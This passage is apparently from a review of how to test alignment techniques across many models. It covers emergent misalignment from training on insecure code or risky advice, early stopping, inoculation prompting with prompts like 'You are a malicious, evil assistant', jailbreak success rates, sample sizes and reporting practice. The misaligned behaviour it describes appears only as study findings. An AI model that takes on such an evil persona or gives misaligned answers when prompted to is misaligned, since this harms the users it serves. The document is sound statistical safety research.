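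Some early-stopped models also misbehave when prompted to. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of them system prompts (standing instructions read before the user's message), such as descriptions of the assistant as evil or malicious. When told it was evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, which is closer to the rate for the copy trained on secure code (36%) than for the fully trained one (74%). In Qwen3-235B, three of the prompts produced misaligned answers 43–48% of the time after early stopping, compared with 52–53% after full training and 21–27% after training on secure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the damage in DeepSeek-V3.1 but mostly hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

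### When the task and the harm arrive together

Early stopping can work only if a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. With the medical data, every model became misaligned before completing 90% of its learning, as measured by training loss. The average safe checkpoint came at 39%, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint.

Schreiber and Goldstein's summary is more encouraging about medical data, reporting that 67% of cases were avoidable. That figure covers only untruthfulness and represents four of six cases. It leaves out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which also became untruthful and again had no safe checkpoint. Including that model lowers the figure to four of seven, or 57%.

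Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that in most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the model learned the task and its training loss fell. They then tried to separate learning from misalignment by changing the learning schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the task at least as well as the other and was also better aligned. The differences they found shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, as measurement noise would.

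That experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one dataset of risky financial advice, so it doesn't contradict the results on code. Together, the two papers suggest that early stopping is useful when the training task is far removed from the harm, but much less useful when the data consists of harmful advice.

Another possible remedy is to retrain the misaligned model on good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The result at first looked remarkable, because about 40 safe examples realigned the model and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

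But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared in the one model they tested, and that model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, although their title suggests it is an illusion.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use a different method, which needs no checkpoints. During fine-tuning, they add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they remove it before the model is used. The idea is that the prompt already accounts for the bad behavior in the training data, so training changes the model's general behavior less. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model on answers in capitalized Spanish while instructing it to always speak Spanish.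 After training, without the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

The method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets in GPT-4.1, and Tan and colleagues repeated the result in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. Three models are too few to show how often it fails. The prompt's wording also matters. In GPT-4.1, prompts with the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" reduced it much less.

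Inoculation is likely to fail on models in which the prompt doesn't elicit the unwanted behavior, and a developer can test for this before training. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report that prompts tend to work better as inoculation if they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly in the original model. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. None of their prompts made a Qwen 2 base model cheat on programming tests, probably because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions.

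*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested three cases in which prompts fail to elicit a trait: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, and flattery in a base model. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all three. Each case tested one trait in one model, so the evidence about base models in particular is thin. If the result holds for other base models, inoculation prompting would be a poor fallback for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the model on which early stopping worked least well.

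Riché and colleagues propose replacing the prompt with a set of LoRA weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these weights while the model learns the task, then discard them. This worked in all three cases. Over nine set-ups in five model families, it also gave the best balance between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, but the results varied so much between set-ups that the size of the advantage is unclear.

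Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can also pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training, even if it has the opposite meaning. Diluting the bad data has a similar result. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

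How easily the misalignment returns may depend on the training run. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that uses an invented word as the cue for bad behavior. Ordinary English synonyms of that word often brought the misalignment back too, but the strength of this effect varied widely between seeds.

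## How many models and runs does it take to find a failing group and to trust it?

A study needs about 29 independent models to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one model in ten. Most of the experiments described so far used between two and twelve. Confirming that a particular trait is linked to failure can take fewer models, as few as eight in a clear-cut case, because researchers can pick models that have the trait. But they have to name the trait in advance and directly test the difference between models with and without it.

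### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose an intervention fails on a share *f* of all models. A model drawn at random escapes the failure with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* independent models all escape it is

chance of missing every failure = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.1 and three models, the chance of a miss is 0.9³, or 73%. To reduce it to 5%, *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29.

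The same equation shows how much a clean record is worth. After no failures in *n* models, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Models tested | Chance of missing a 10% failure rate | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 12 | 28% | 22% |
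| 29 | 5% | 10% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% |

So a paper that reports success on three models out of three hasn't ruled out failure on most models.

Even 29 models is an optimistic estimate. It gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but a single failing model has hundreds of traits, any of which might be the reason it failed. A 95% chance of seeing at least two failures takes 46 models, and at least three takes 61. Noise in the safety test also raises these numbers. If the test detects a failing model only 80% of the time, a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure takes 36 models instead of 29.

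The formula also assumes researchers draw models at random from the ones they care about. In practice they test popular open models small enough for their hardware, and a bound based on those is weak evidence about a commercial model 50 times larger.

### Twelve models can count as six

Because models from one family have so much in common, an intervention that fails on one of them is more likely to fail on the others. The second and third models therefore add less information than the first. The usual correction for *n* models in families of *m* is

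effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the effects on two models of the same family. For 12 models in four families of three, with *ρ* = 0.5, the effective number is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6.

More models from the same four families would hardly help. The effective number of models can't exceed 4/0.5 = 8, however many the team adds. A thirteenth model would raise the effective number from 6.0 to only 6.04 if it came from one of those families, but to 6.8 if it came from a new one.

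The correction is exact for the standard error of the average effect but only approximate for the chance of detecting a failure. If 10% of models fail, the chance that these 12 include none of them is between 43% and 53%, depending on how the failures cluster within families. It would be 28% if the 12 models were independent.

It's unclear whether 0.5 is a realistic correlation, because nobody has enough models per family yet to estimate it well. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code used 12 models from four families, and their average shifts imply a correlation of about 0.6. But this comes almost entirely from the two DeepSeek models, and without them it drops to about 0.1. Families also aren't fully separate, since the InternVL3 models contain Qwen2.5 language models.

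How to count models also depends on which failures are of interest. HyperSafe worked on all 24 of its held-out checkpoints, which came from two starting models. For failures that depend on the starting model, this is a sample of two, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. If the 24 checkpoints were independent models, the bound would be 12%.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats one training run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. A researcher who tests an intervention on 20 checkpoints from one pretraining run can learn how the effect changes during training, but has still tested only one run.

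### Dividing a budget between starting models and runs

New starting models and repeated runs compete for the same computing time. Let *c*(start) be the cost of training a starting model, and *c*(run) the cost of applying the intervention to it once and testing the result. A study with *I* starting models and *J* runs on each costs *I* × (*c*(start) + *J* × *c*(run)). The variance of its average effect, as given earlier, is (σ²(between) + σ²(within)/*J*) / *I*. Multiplying the two cancels *I* and leaves an expression in *J* alone, which is smallest when

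*J* = √[ (1 − ICC)/ICC × *c*(start)/*c*(run) ]

where the ICC is the share of variance that comes from the starting models. Lanyon and colleagues round *J* up to a whole number and spend the budget on as many starting models as it will cover.

If the ICC is 0.5, and it takes 1,000 seconds to train a starting model and 200 to unlearn and evaluate, the formula gives √(1 × 5) = 2.2. The team should therefore do three runs on each starting model, which takes 1,600 seconds per model. The table compares this with other ways to use 16,000 seconds, assuming that single results have a total standard deviation of 10 points.

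| Runs on each starting model | Starting models | Standard error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 1 | 7.1 |

The exact number of runs hardly matters as long as it's small, but using all the time on one starting model makes the result worse. Two starting models with a single run on each would give the same 7.1 points in 2,400 seconds instead of 16,000.

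Lanyon and colleagues also work out how many starting models a given precision requires. For a 95% interval of total width *W*,

*I* = (3.92/*W*)² × total variance × (ICC + (1 − ICC)/*J*)

In the example, knowing the average to within 5 points either way (*W* = 10) takes 11 starting models with three runs each, and knowing it to within 2 points takes 65. For their image classifiers, knowing forget accuracy to within one point either way would take about 12 starting models for Bad Teacher and 184 for UNSIR. These counts are averages over ten forgotten classes, and the number needed varied so much between classes that the standard deviation is larger than the average for both methods. A team with one particular class to forget could therefore need far fewer or far more models than these averages.

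Nobody knows the ICC or the total variance before starting. A pilot can estimate them, but a small pilot does so imprecisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three runs of one fine-tuning recipe that differed only in their seed. Two averaged about 76% accuracy and the third averaged 68.7%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have narrowed the interval to between 3.0 and 8.0.

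The third run looked more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs, and the paper gives the failure rate as roughly one run in three. But one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

### When the starting model is a pretraining run

Starting models require far more computing time when each needs its own pretraining run. For the seven-billion-parameter models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, each pretraining run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. If applying and testing an intervention took 150 GPU-hours and the ICC were 0.5, the budget formula would give ten post-training runs for each pretraining run. Pretraining would still use 91% of the computing time.

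Twenty-nine such pretraining runs would take 435,000 GPU-hours. They would cost about $1.3 million at $3 per GPU-hour, the price that *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) assumes for newer chips. For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a safety project that pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, did all its pretraining under a contract worth $476,000.

Many pretraining papers therefore use one seed. *SPICE* (2026) acknowledges this, explains that the money was better spent on tuning, and cites a related experiment in which validation loss varied by at most 0.011 between seeds. That argument is fair for results about loss but not for safety, because models with nearly equal losses can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, as Yang and Park's city models did. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three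 seeds for each of its main designs on web text at seven billion parameters. That is unusually many, but a failure that affects one run in ten would still be absent from all three runs 73% of the time.

Several substitutes cost less, and each leaves something out.

Training smaller models is the most direct way to fit in more runs. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 530 GPU-hours for a model with 70 million parameters and 5,700 for one with a billion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used newer chips and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a fixed 100 billion tokens in 790 GPU-hours. Ignoring the hardware difference, one seven-billion-parameter run would take as many GPU-hours as 19 of these 1.7-billion-parameter runs. Experiments on small models can show that pretraining runs vary and which interventions are sensitive to that variation, but not how often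 a large model fails, particularly for problems such as emergent misalignment, where the largest models were among the worst affected.

Running more post-training seeds on one base model costs very little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares a range of methods, model sizes and seeds using about 235 GPU-hours, or $705. Running more seeds is the right way to find a failure that depends on the post-training seed, but it can't reveal one that depends on the pretraining run.

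(Repeats also need checking. The software in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* at first failed to pass on the seed, so many supposed repeats were identical to the last byte. The team noticed and trained five methods again with three real seeds each. A standard deviation of exactly zero is a reason to look at the code.)

Public suites of pretrained models change the calculation most, because they bring *c*(start) close to zero. The formula then gives *J* = 1, so the best plan is to use every available starting model once before repeating any. If Chang and colleagues had pretrained their own base models, at 745 GPU-hours for pretraining and 30 for post-training, and with an ICC of 0.63, they would have needed four post-training seeds per base model to use their compute efficiently. Because *DataDecide* had released the base models, they were able to use 75 of them.

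Released models from different developers are also free to download, and they are the best way to look for failures at realistic sizes. But a failure in one of them is hard to explain, because the models differ in architecture, data, size and post-training all at once, and any of these differences could be the cause.

### Aspirin and star signs

Once some models have failed, it is easy to find something they have in common, even if it has nothing to do with the failure. A well-known example from medicine is ISIS-2, a randomized trial published in 1988 that included 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks by 23%. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise deaths by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra and to cut them by 28% among everyone else. Star signs don't affect how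 aspirin works, and the investigators published this result to show that subgroup analysis can produce false findings.

There are 66 ways to choose two signs from 12. In a large enough set of comparisons, some pair will look bad by luck.

The same arithmetic applies to traits of models. A researcher who checks ten independent traits, each at the 5% significance level, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 traits, the chance is 64%. There are many traits to check, such as family, size, release date, tokenizer, and whether the model is a base or chat version.

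With few models, counting the possible arrangements shows how easily a pattern of failures could arise by chance. Suppose 12 models come from four families of three, and two of them fail. If failures had nothing to do with family, both would come from the same family 18% of the time (12 of the 66 possible pairs). If three fail, all three would come from one family only 1.8% of the time (4 of 220). The second result is much stronger evidence that family matters, but only if the researcher had planned to look at family. A researcher who would have accepted a match on any of ten such traits had about a 17% chance of finding one by luck.

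The best remedy is to name the trait, then repeat the experiment on new models with and without it. If the trait is unrelated to failure and four of eight new models fail, the chance that they are exactly the four with the trait is 1 in 70. With three models in each group, the chance of such a split is 1 in 20, which only just reaches the conventional threshold for significance. The models also have to be independent, so four fine-tuned versions of one base model don't count as four.

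### Significant in one group, not in the other

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose an intervention lowers harmful answers by 6 points in family A and by 4 points in family B, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first effect is 2.4 standard errors from zero (*p* = 0.02) and the second is 1.6 (*p* = 0.11). A paper might then report that the intervention works on A but not on B.

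The claim is about a difference, so the test has to be as well. An interaction test divides the difference between the effects by its own standard error:

*z* = (effect in A − effect in B) / √(SE²(A) + SE²(B))

Here it is 2/3.5, or 0.6, which is no evidence that the families differ at all.

Interaction tests, which check whether a technique's effect differs between groups, need a lot of data. If a study divides its models equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference in effect is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many models as detecting the average effect.

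An interaction test doesn't protect against searching through many groups, either. In ISIS-2, the effects for the two groups of star signs were 37 percentage points apart, with standard errors of 13 and 5 points. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of 0.008. Correcting for the search by multiplying by the 66 possible pairs of star signs raises the *p*-value to about 0.5.

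### An interaction test across six models

With more than two models, the test asks whether the effects are more spread out than their standard errors allow. For independent estimates, it adds up

sum of ((effect on model *i* − weighted average effect) / SEᵢ)²

If the intervention affected all *k* models equally, the total should be near *k* − 1.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind. Its benchmark has 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. A model's sensitivity is how much less often it takes the action in the unsafe version than in the safe one.

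The team then changed how the prompt presented the choice in two ways. One, a "checkpoint" framing, told the model that only this decision was wanted. The other restricted the model to taking the action or stopping. The statistics are the same for changes to the prompt as for changes to the weights.

| Model | Effect of checkpoint framing, in points | Effect of restricting the options, in points |
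|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | +10.9 | −4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +16.4 | −6.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +29.3 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.1 | +20.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +8.4 | −0.4 |

The framing made all six models more sensitive, though by different amounts. Restricting the options helped three models, hurt two and had almost no effect on MiniMax-M3. If the models all responded equally, the test statistic would be around 5 and would exceed 11.1 only one time in 20. Chen and colleagues got 107 for the framing and 381 for the restriction. The differences remained when they accounted for some situations being built from the same template.

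So the six models differ, at least on situations like these, but it's unclear why. The three models that the restriction helped all come from Chinese developers, and the two that it hurt come from Mistral and Google. However, a trait shared by three of the five would match this split by chance one time in ten, and MiniMax, also Chinese, doesn't fit the pattern. The test treats the 300 pairs as a sample from a larger set of situations but doesn't treat the six models as a sample of models, so it can't predict how the restriction would affect a seventh.

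### A safety instruction that backfired in Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports what looks like a failing group defined by both language and model. In each simulation, ten copies of a language model played residents of a closed facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. In some simulations, every copy had an English instruction to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. The study used keyword counts to score each conversation for "collective pathology". The score rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective language.

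The table shows the effect of giving the instruction to all ten copies, in standard deviations. A positive number means the instruction made the group worse. The last column shows the amount of protective language in Japanese with the instruction, as a multiple of the amount without it.

| Model | Simulations per condition | English | Japanese | Protective language in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
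| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | −1.84 | +0.77 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −1.21 | −0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | −0.62 | −0.14 | 0.99 |

Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire" and concludes that it is specific to Llama. This interpretation involves three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

There is good evidence that the instruction works differently in English and Japanese on Llama. The two effects are 2.6 standard deviations apart, which is about 4.5 standard errors.

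It is less certain that the technique does harm in Japanese. The *p*-value is 0.038, and Fukui had not predicted a reversal. The experiment was exploratory, and the pilot had suggested four other hypotheses, none of which held up.

The claim that the harm is specific to Llama is the weakest, because it rests on a significant result in one model and non-significant results in the other two. In an interaction test with the usual formula for standard errors, Llama is 1.27 above GPT-4o-mini (*p* = 0.03) and 0.92 above Qwen (*p* = 0.12). Testing all three models together gives *p* = 0.08, or about 0.13 with standard errors inferred from Fukui's wider interval for Llama. The models may well differ, but these data don't establish that they do.

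The temperature also differed between models, at 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for the others. More importantly, Fukui checked whether the instruction was having its intended effect by requiring at least 1.2 times as much protective language. Llama passed this check easily in both languages, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen failed it in both. The missing reversal in those two models could therefore mean that they are robust or that they did not respond to the instruction. Fukui acknowledges this, and points out that pathology still fell in English.

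Ten simulations per condition were also too few. If the true effect in GPT-4o-mini were as large as in Llama, a standard two-sided test would have detected it less than 40% of the time, below the 72% that Fukui estimated in advance.

A follow-up in 16 languages, again with Llama, shows how easily a test can seem to confirm a subgroup without providing evidence for it. After a first round, Fukui sorted the languages into eight where the instruction had raised pathology and eight where it had lowered it, then reported that the two groups' changes did not overlap (*p* < 0.001). They couldn't have overlapped, because the groups were defined by the sign of the change. Random numbers sorted the same way would pass that test. Fukui did register the grouping before collecting a second round of data, which is good practice. In the subsequent analysis, the instruction clearly lowered pathology in one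 group, but in the group where it had seemed to do harm, its average effect was not significantly different from zero.

Testing one Llama model also can't show that the reversal is a trait of the Llama family, let alone of the architecture, as Fukui suggests. A better test would first confirm that four separately pretrained Llama models and four models from other developers each respond to the instruction in Japanese, then run them all at the same temperature. If the instruction backfired on all four Llama models and none of the others, a model's family would be worth acting on.

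## How should papers report variation between models?

A paper should report the result of every training run on every model it tested, and state what changed between runs. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they need. An average with a confidence interval isn't enough, because it doesn't show what is likely to happen on the next model someone tries. Few papers on alignment methods report all of this, but two from 2026 report part of it.

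### Seven models with one run, one model with three

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from four families to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. Each model rewrote its own answers to be safe and more useful, and was then fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. A judge model compared answers from before and after fine-tuning and rated nearly all the pairs equally harmless, so the variation is in helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred each answer.

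| Model | New answer more helpful | Original more helpful | Lead of the new answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.7 | 9.1 | +80.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.0 | 8.4 | +75.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1 | 16.4 | +62.7 |
| Phi-4 | 64.5 | 19.2 | +45.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.4 | 23.0 | +39.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.4 | 54.3 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.2 | 60.8 | −26.6 |

Readers couldn't tell from the average lead of 37 points that both Mistral models got worse, but they can see it because the paper lists every model. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that the Mistral family may be harder to steer, but they guessed this after seeing the results. Two failures picked at random from these seven models would share a family one time in seven, and Mistral 7B did improve when it learned from a larger model's rewritten answers instead of its own.

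The team trained each model only once because using several seeds for every model would have exceeded their computing budget. Instead, they drew five sets of answers to the same 50 prompts from each of two trained models. The new answers won 89.4% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and 70.7% for Phi-4, with a standard deviation of 3.1. They state that this measures only sampling noise and doesn't replace retraining. Without that statement, a reader who saw "89.4 ± 3.9 over five seeds" would probably assume five training runs.

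The paper's significance tests are easier to misread. The asterisks in its main table come from a t-test on three equal parts of the data. These parts are one set of answers scored on three sets of prompts, which readers may mistake for three repeats of the experiment.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The team repeated the training with three seeds on Qwen2.5-7B and reported all three results, next to three runs of a rival method called MAGIC. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% of the time after DACE, and 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% after MAGIC. The team also lists the differences between methods that the repeated runs don't support. For example, the two methods' models answered 94.1% and 94.2% of harmless requests on XSTest, which they treat as noise.

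Yu and colleagues say their main safety margins are 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. By their own figures, the margins on the four tests they list are only about 3 to 10 times the larger standard deviation, which is still convincing for Qwen2.5-7B.

The repeated runs on Qwen2.5-7B are less helpful for judging the other two models, which the team trained once each. On the same jailbreaks, DACE led MAGIC by 13.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.9 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 on Qwen2.5-14B. If results vary as much between seeds on Llama as on Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.7 points, so a 2.9-point lead could be luck. Extra seeds are more useful where the margin is small, but the team ran them on the model with the largest margin on this test.

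### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

Both papers report more than is usual. According to Fraser and colleagues, researchers usually run experiments on fine-tuning and safety only once because of the cost. Nobody seems to have counted recently how many alignment papers use several seeds. Varoquaux's *Survey of Machine Learning Experimental Methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* describes a questionnaire that asked authors at the two conferences how they used seeds, but their papers came out before most of the research on fine-tuning chat models.

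Conferences could change this practice. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest in machine learning, requires authors to state in a checklist attached to the paper whether they report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. The guidelines, which *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reproduces, ask authors to state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The last point is easy to neglect. If gains on eight models average 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 3.5, and an unlabelled "10 ± 3.5" makes the gains look more consistent across models than they are.

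The guidelines list the split between training and test data, the initialization, the random drawing of a parameter, and the overall run as examples of variation, but not the choice of starting model. Authors can also answer "yes" without repeating any training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reports several seeds for an experiment on a small neural network, but only *p*-values from a binomial test for its language model. The answer in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more useful because it gives the mean and one standard deviation over three seeds, and explains that the seeds changed the order of the data and which part of it the model saw.

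Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the official guidance (*paper information checklist*) lists computing cost as an acceptable one. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, answers "no" on the grounds that its improvements are large, repeating the experiments would be expensive, and single runs are "standard in the LLM community". A large improvement is less likely to be the result of noise between runs, but the method could still fail on a different starting model.

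Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how the question grew. He finds the original 2021 version reasonable, since some training methods give stable results and others vary wildly, but he objects to the statistics that the organizers added later. By 2023 the question still gave repeated runs with different seeds as its example, but it also accepted other information about statistical significance, and the long guidelines followed in 2024. His objection seems partly justified here, because a short instruction to repeat the training and print the results would help readers more than a well-defined error bar on the wrong quantity.

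Even a strict rule about reporting seeds would not cover differences between models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* calls for benchmarks to include sensitivity to the seed, but it tests its five seeds on only one model, RoBERTa-large.

### An interval for the next model

Suppose a team tests a safety technique on eight models and finds that it lowers harmful answers by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between models. (Here a fall in harmful answers counts as a positive gain.) The 95% confidence interval for the average is

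average ± *t* × SD / √*n* = 10 ± 2.36 × 10 / √8 ≈ 2 to 18

The multiplier *t* is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because the team estimated the standard deviation from only eight results. The whole interval is above zero, but that does not guarantee that the technique will help the next model.

But the interval is about the average over all such models. The gain on one new model can differ from the measured average for two reasons. The measured average is itself off by some amount, with variance SD²/*n*, and the new model differs from the true average, with variance SD². The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the 95% prediction interval is

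average ± *t* × SD × √(1 + 1/*n*) = 10 ± 2.36 × 10 × √1.125 ≈ −15 to 35

So the data show a clear average gain but are also compatible with a 15-point increase in harmful answers on the next model. Testing more models narrows the two intervals by very different amounts, as the table shows for the same average and standard deviation.

| Models tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next model |
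|---|---|---|
| 3 | −15 to 35 | −40 to 60 |
| 8 | 2 to 18 | −15 to 35 |
| 20 | 5 to 15 | −11 to 31 |
| 100 | 8 to 12 | −10 to 30 |

With enough models, the confidence interval for the average becomes very narrow, but the prediction interval for a new model levels off at about 20 points either side of the average, because models differ by that much.

The prediction interval can also mislead, because it assumes the gains follow a bell curve. Suppose the eight gains were 18, 16, 16, 15, 14, 13, −5 and −7. Their average is exactly 10 and their standard deviation exactly 10, so both intervals are the same as before. But the bell curve gives the next model a 38% chance of a gain between 0 and 12 points, where none of the eight lies. A better forecast would be roughly a three-in-four chance of a gain in the teens and a one-in-four chance of harm of about 6 points. Listing the eight gains makes this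 split obvious and takes less space than the formula.

The formula can fail more obviously on real results. For the seven leads in the SHARD table, it gives a prediction interval of −75 to 149 points, although a lead can't exceed 100. The NeurIPS guidelines warn against symmetric error bars that go out of range.

A cruder forecast doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve. If the next model is a random draw from the same population as the eight tested, it is equally likely to take any of the nine places in the ranking. So it has a one-in-nine chance of doing worse than all eight, and a seven-in-nine chance of landing between the worst and the best. The team would have to test 39 models to raise the chance of landing in that range to 95%.

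### Other ways to summarize the same eight models

Researchers have proposed several other summaries, and on these eight models they give quite different impressions.

| Summary | Result for the eight models, in points unless marked |
|---|---|
| Average, with 95% confidence interval | 10 (2 to 18) |
| Interquartile mean | 14.5 |
| Worst model | −7 |
| Share of models harmed, with 95% interval | 25% (3% to 65%) |

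*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller, recommends reporting a standard error for every score, calculated from the answers to individual questions. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, because it needs no new training and shows whether a model's 5-point loss is more than measurement noise. But the standard error reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not from the choice of model, as with the intervals in the SafeEvo experiments.

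Agarwal and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), proposed the interquartile mean for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms on a few runs each. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one extreme run can't determine which algorithm looks better. This is useful for finding which algorithm usually wins, but it can be the wrong measure for safety. In the example, it drops both models that the technique harmed. The paper also recommends plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, which would show both failures.

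*HiBayES* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models, which treat answers as grouped within larger units, such as the models that produced them. This suits data in which some models have more runs or more prompts than others, and it can estimate each source of variation in one step. A hierarchical model also adjusts each result towards the average, by more when the measurement is noisier. In the simplest version,

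estimate = *w* × (measured gain) + (1 − *w*) × (average gain), with *w* = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + SE²)

where σ(between) is the standard deviation between models and SE is the standard error of the measurement. If σ(between) is 10 and the standard error is 3, *w* is 0.92, and the worst model's −7 becomes −5.6. If the standard error is 10, *w* is 0.5, and the −7 becomes a gain of 1.5. That is the best guess if the gains follow a bell curve. If they fall into two clusters, the adjustment has just turned a failure into a success. A more elaborate hierarchical model can allow for clusters, but eight models are too few to check whether it fits. Authors who use one should print the unadjusted results as well.

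Reporting the result for the worst model prevents a paper from hiding a failure behind an average. But the worst result becomes more extreme as a team tests more models, even if the technique is no worse. If the true average gain is 10 points and the standard deviation across models is 10, the worst of three models would gain 1.5 points on average, the worst of eight would lose 4, and the worst of 100 would lose 15. Papers should therefore always report the number of models tested alongside the worst result. Two papers that tested different numbers of models shouldn't be compared on their worst results, because the more thorough one will tend to look worse.

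The share of models harmed doesn't drift in this way, and it is what most people want to know about a safety technique. But it is imprecise with few models, as the interval of 3% to 65% shows, and it doesn't measure how bad the harm is. It also depends on what counts as harm. If a technique did nothing, noise would make about half of the models look slightly worse. Before seeing the results, authors should therefore choose the smallest rise that will count as harm, such as 3 points, and make sure it is clearly larger than the noise.

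### Who needs which number

A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better in general needs the average difference between them on the same models, with a confidence interval that reflects variation between models and not only between prompts. Papers already report the average difference, but it is the right figure only for this question.

Developers deciding whether to try a technique on a new model need to know what share of models it failed on and whether it worked on those models with another seed. If the gains form a single cluster, developers can also use the prediction interval to estimate how large the benefit or harm could be.

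A regulator or standards body considering a technique for every model should look at the size of the worst failure and the upper end of the interval for the share of models harmed. In the example, that upper end is 65%, which is far too high for a general recommendation, however good the average is.

Someone who uses one of the tested models needs only the row for that model.

### Objections to fuller reporting

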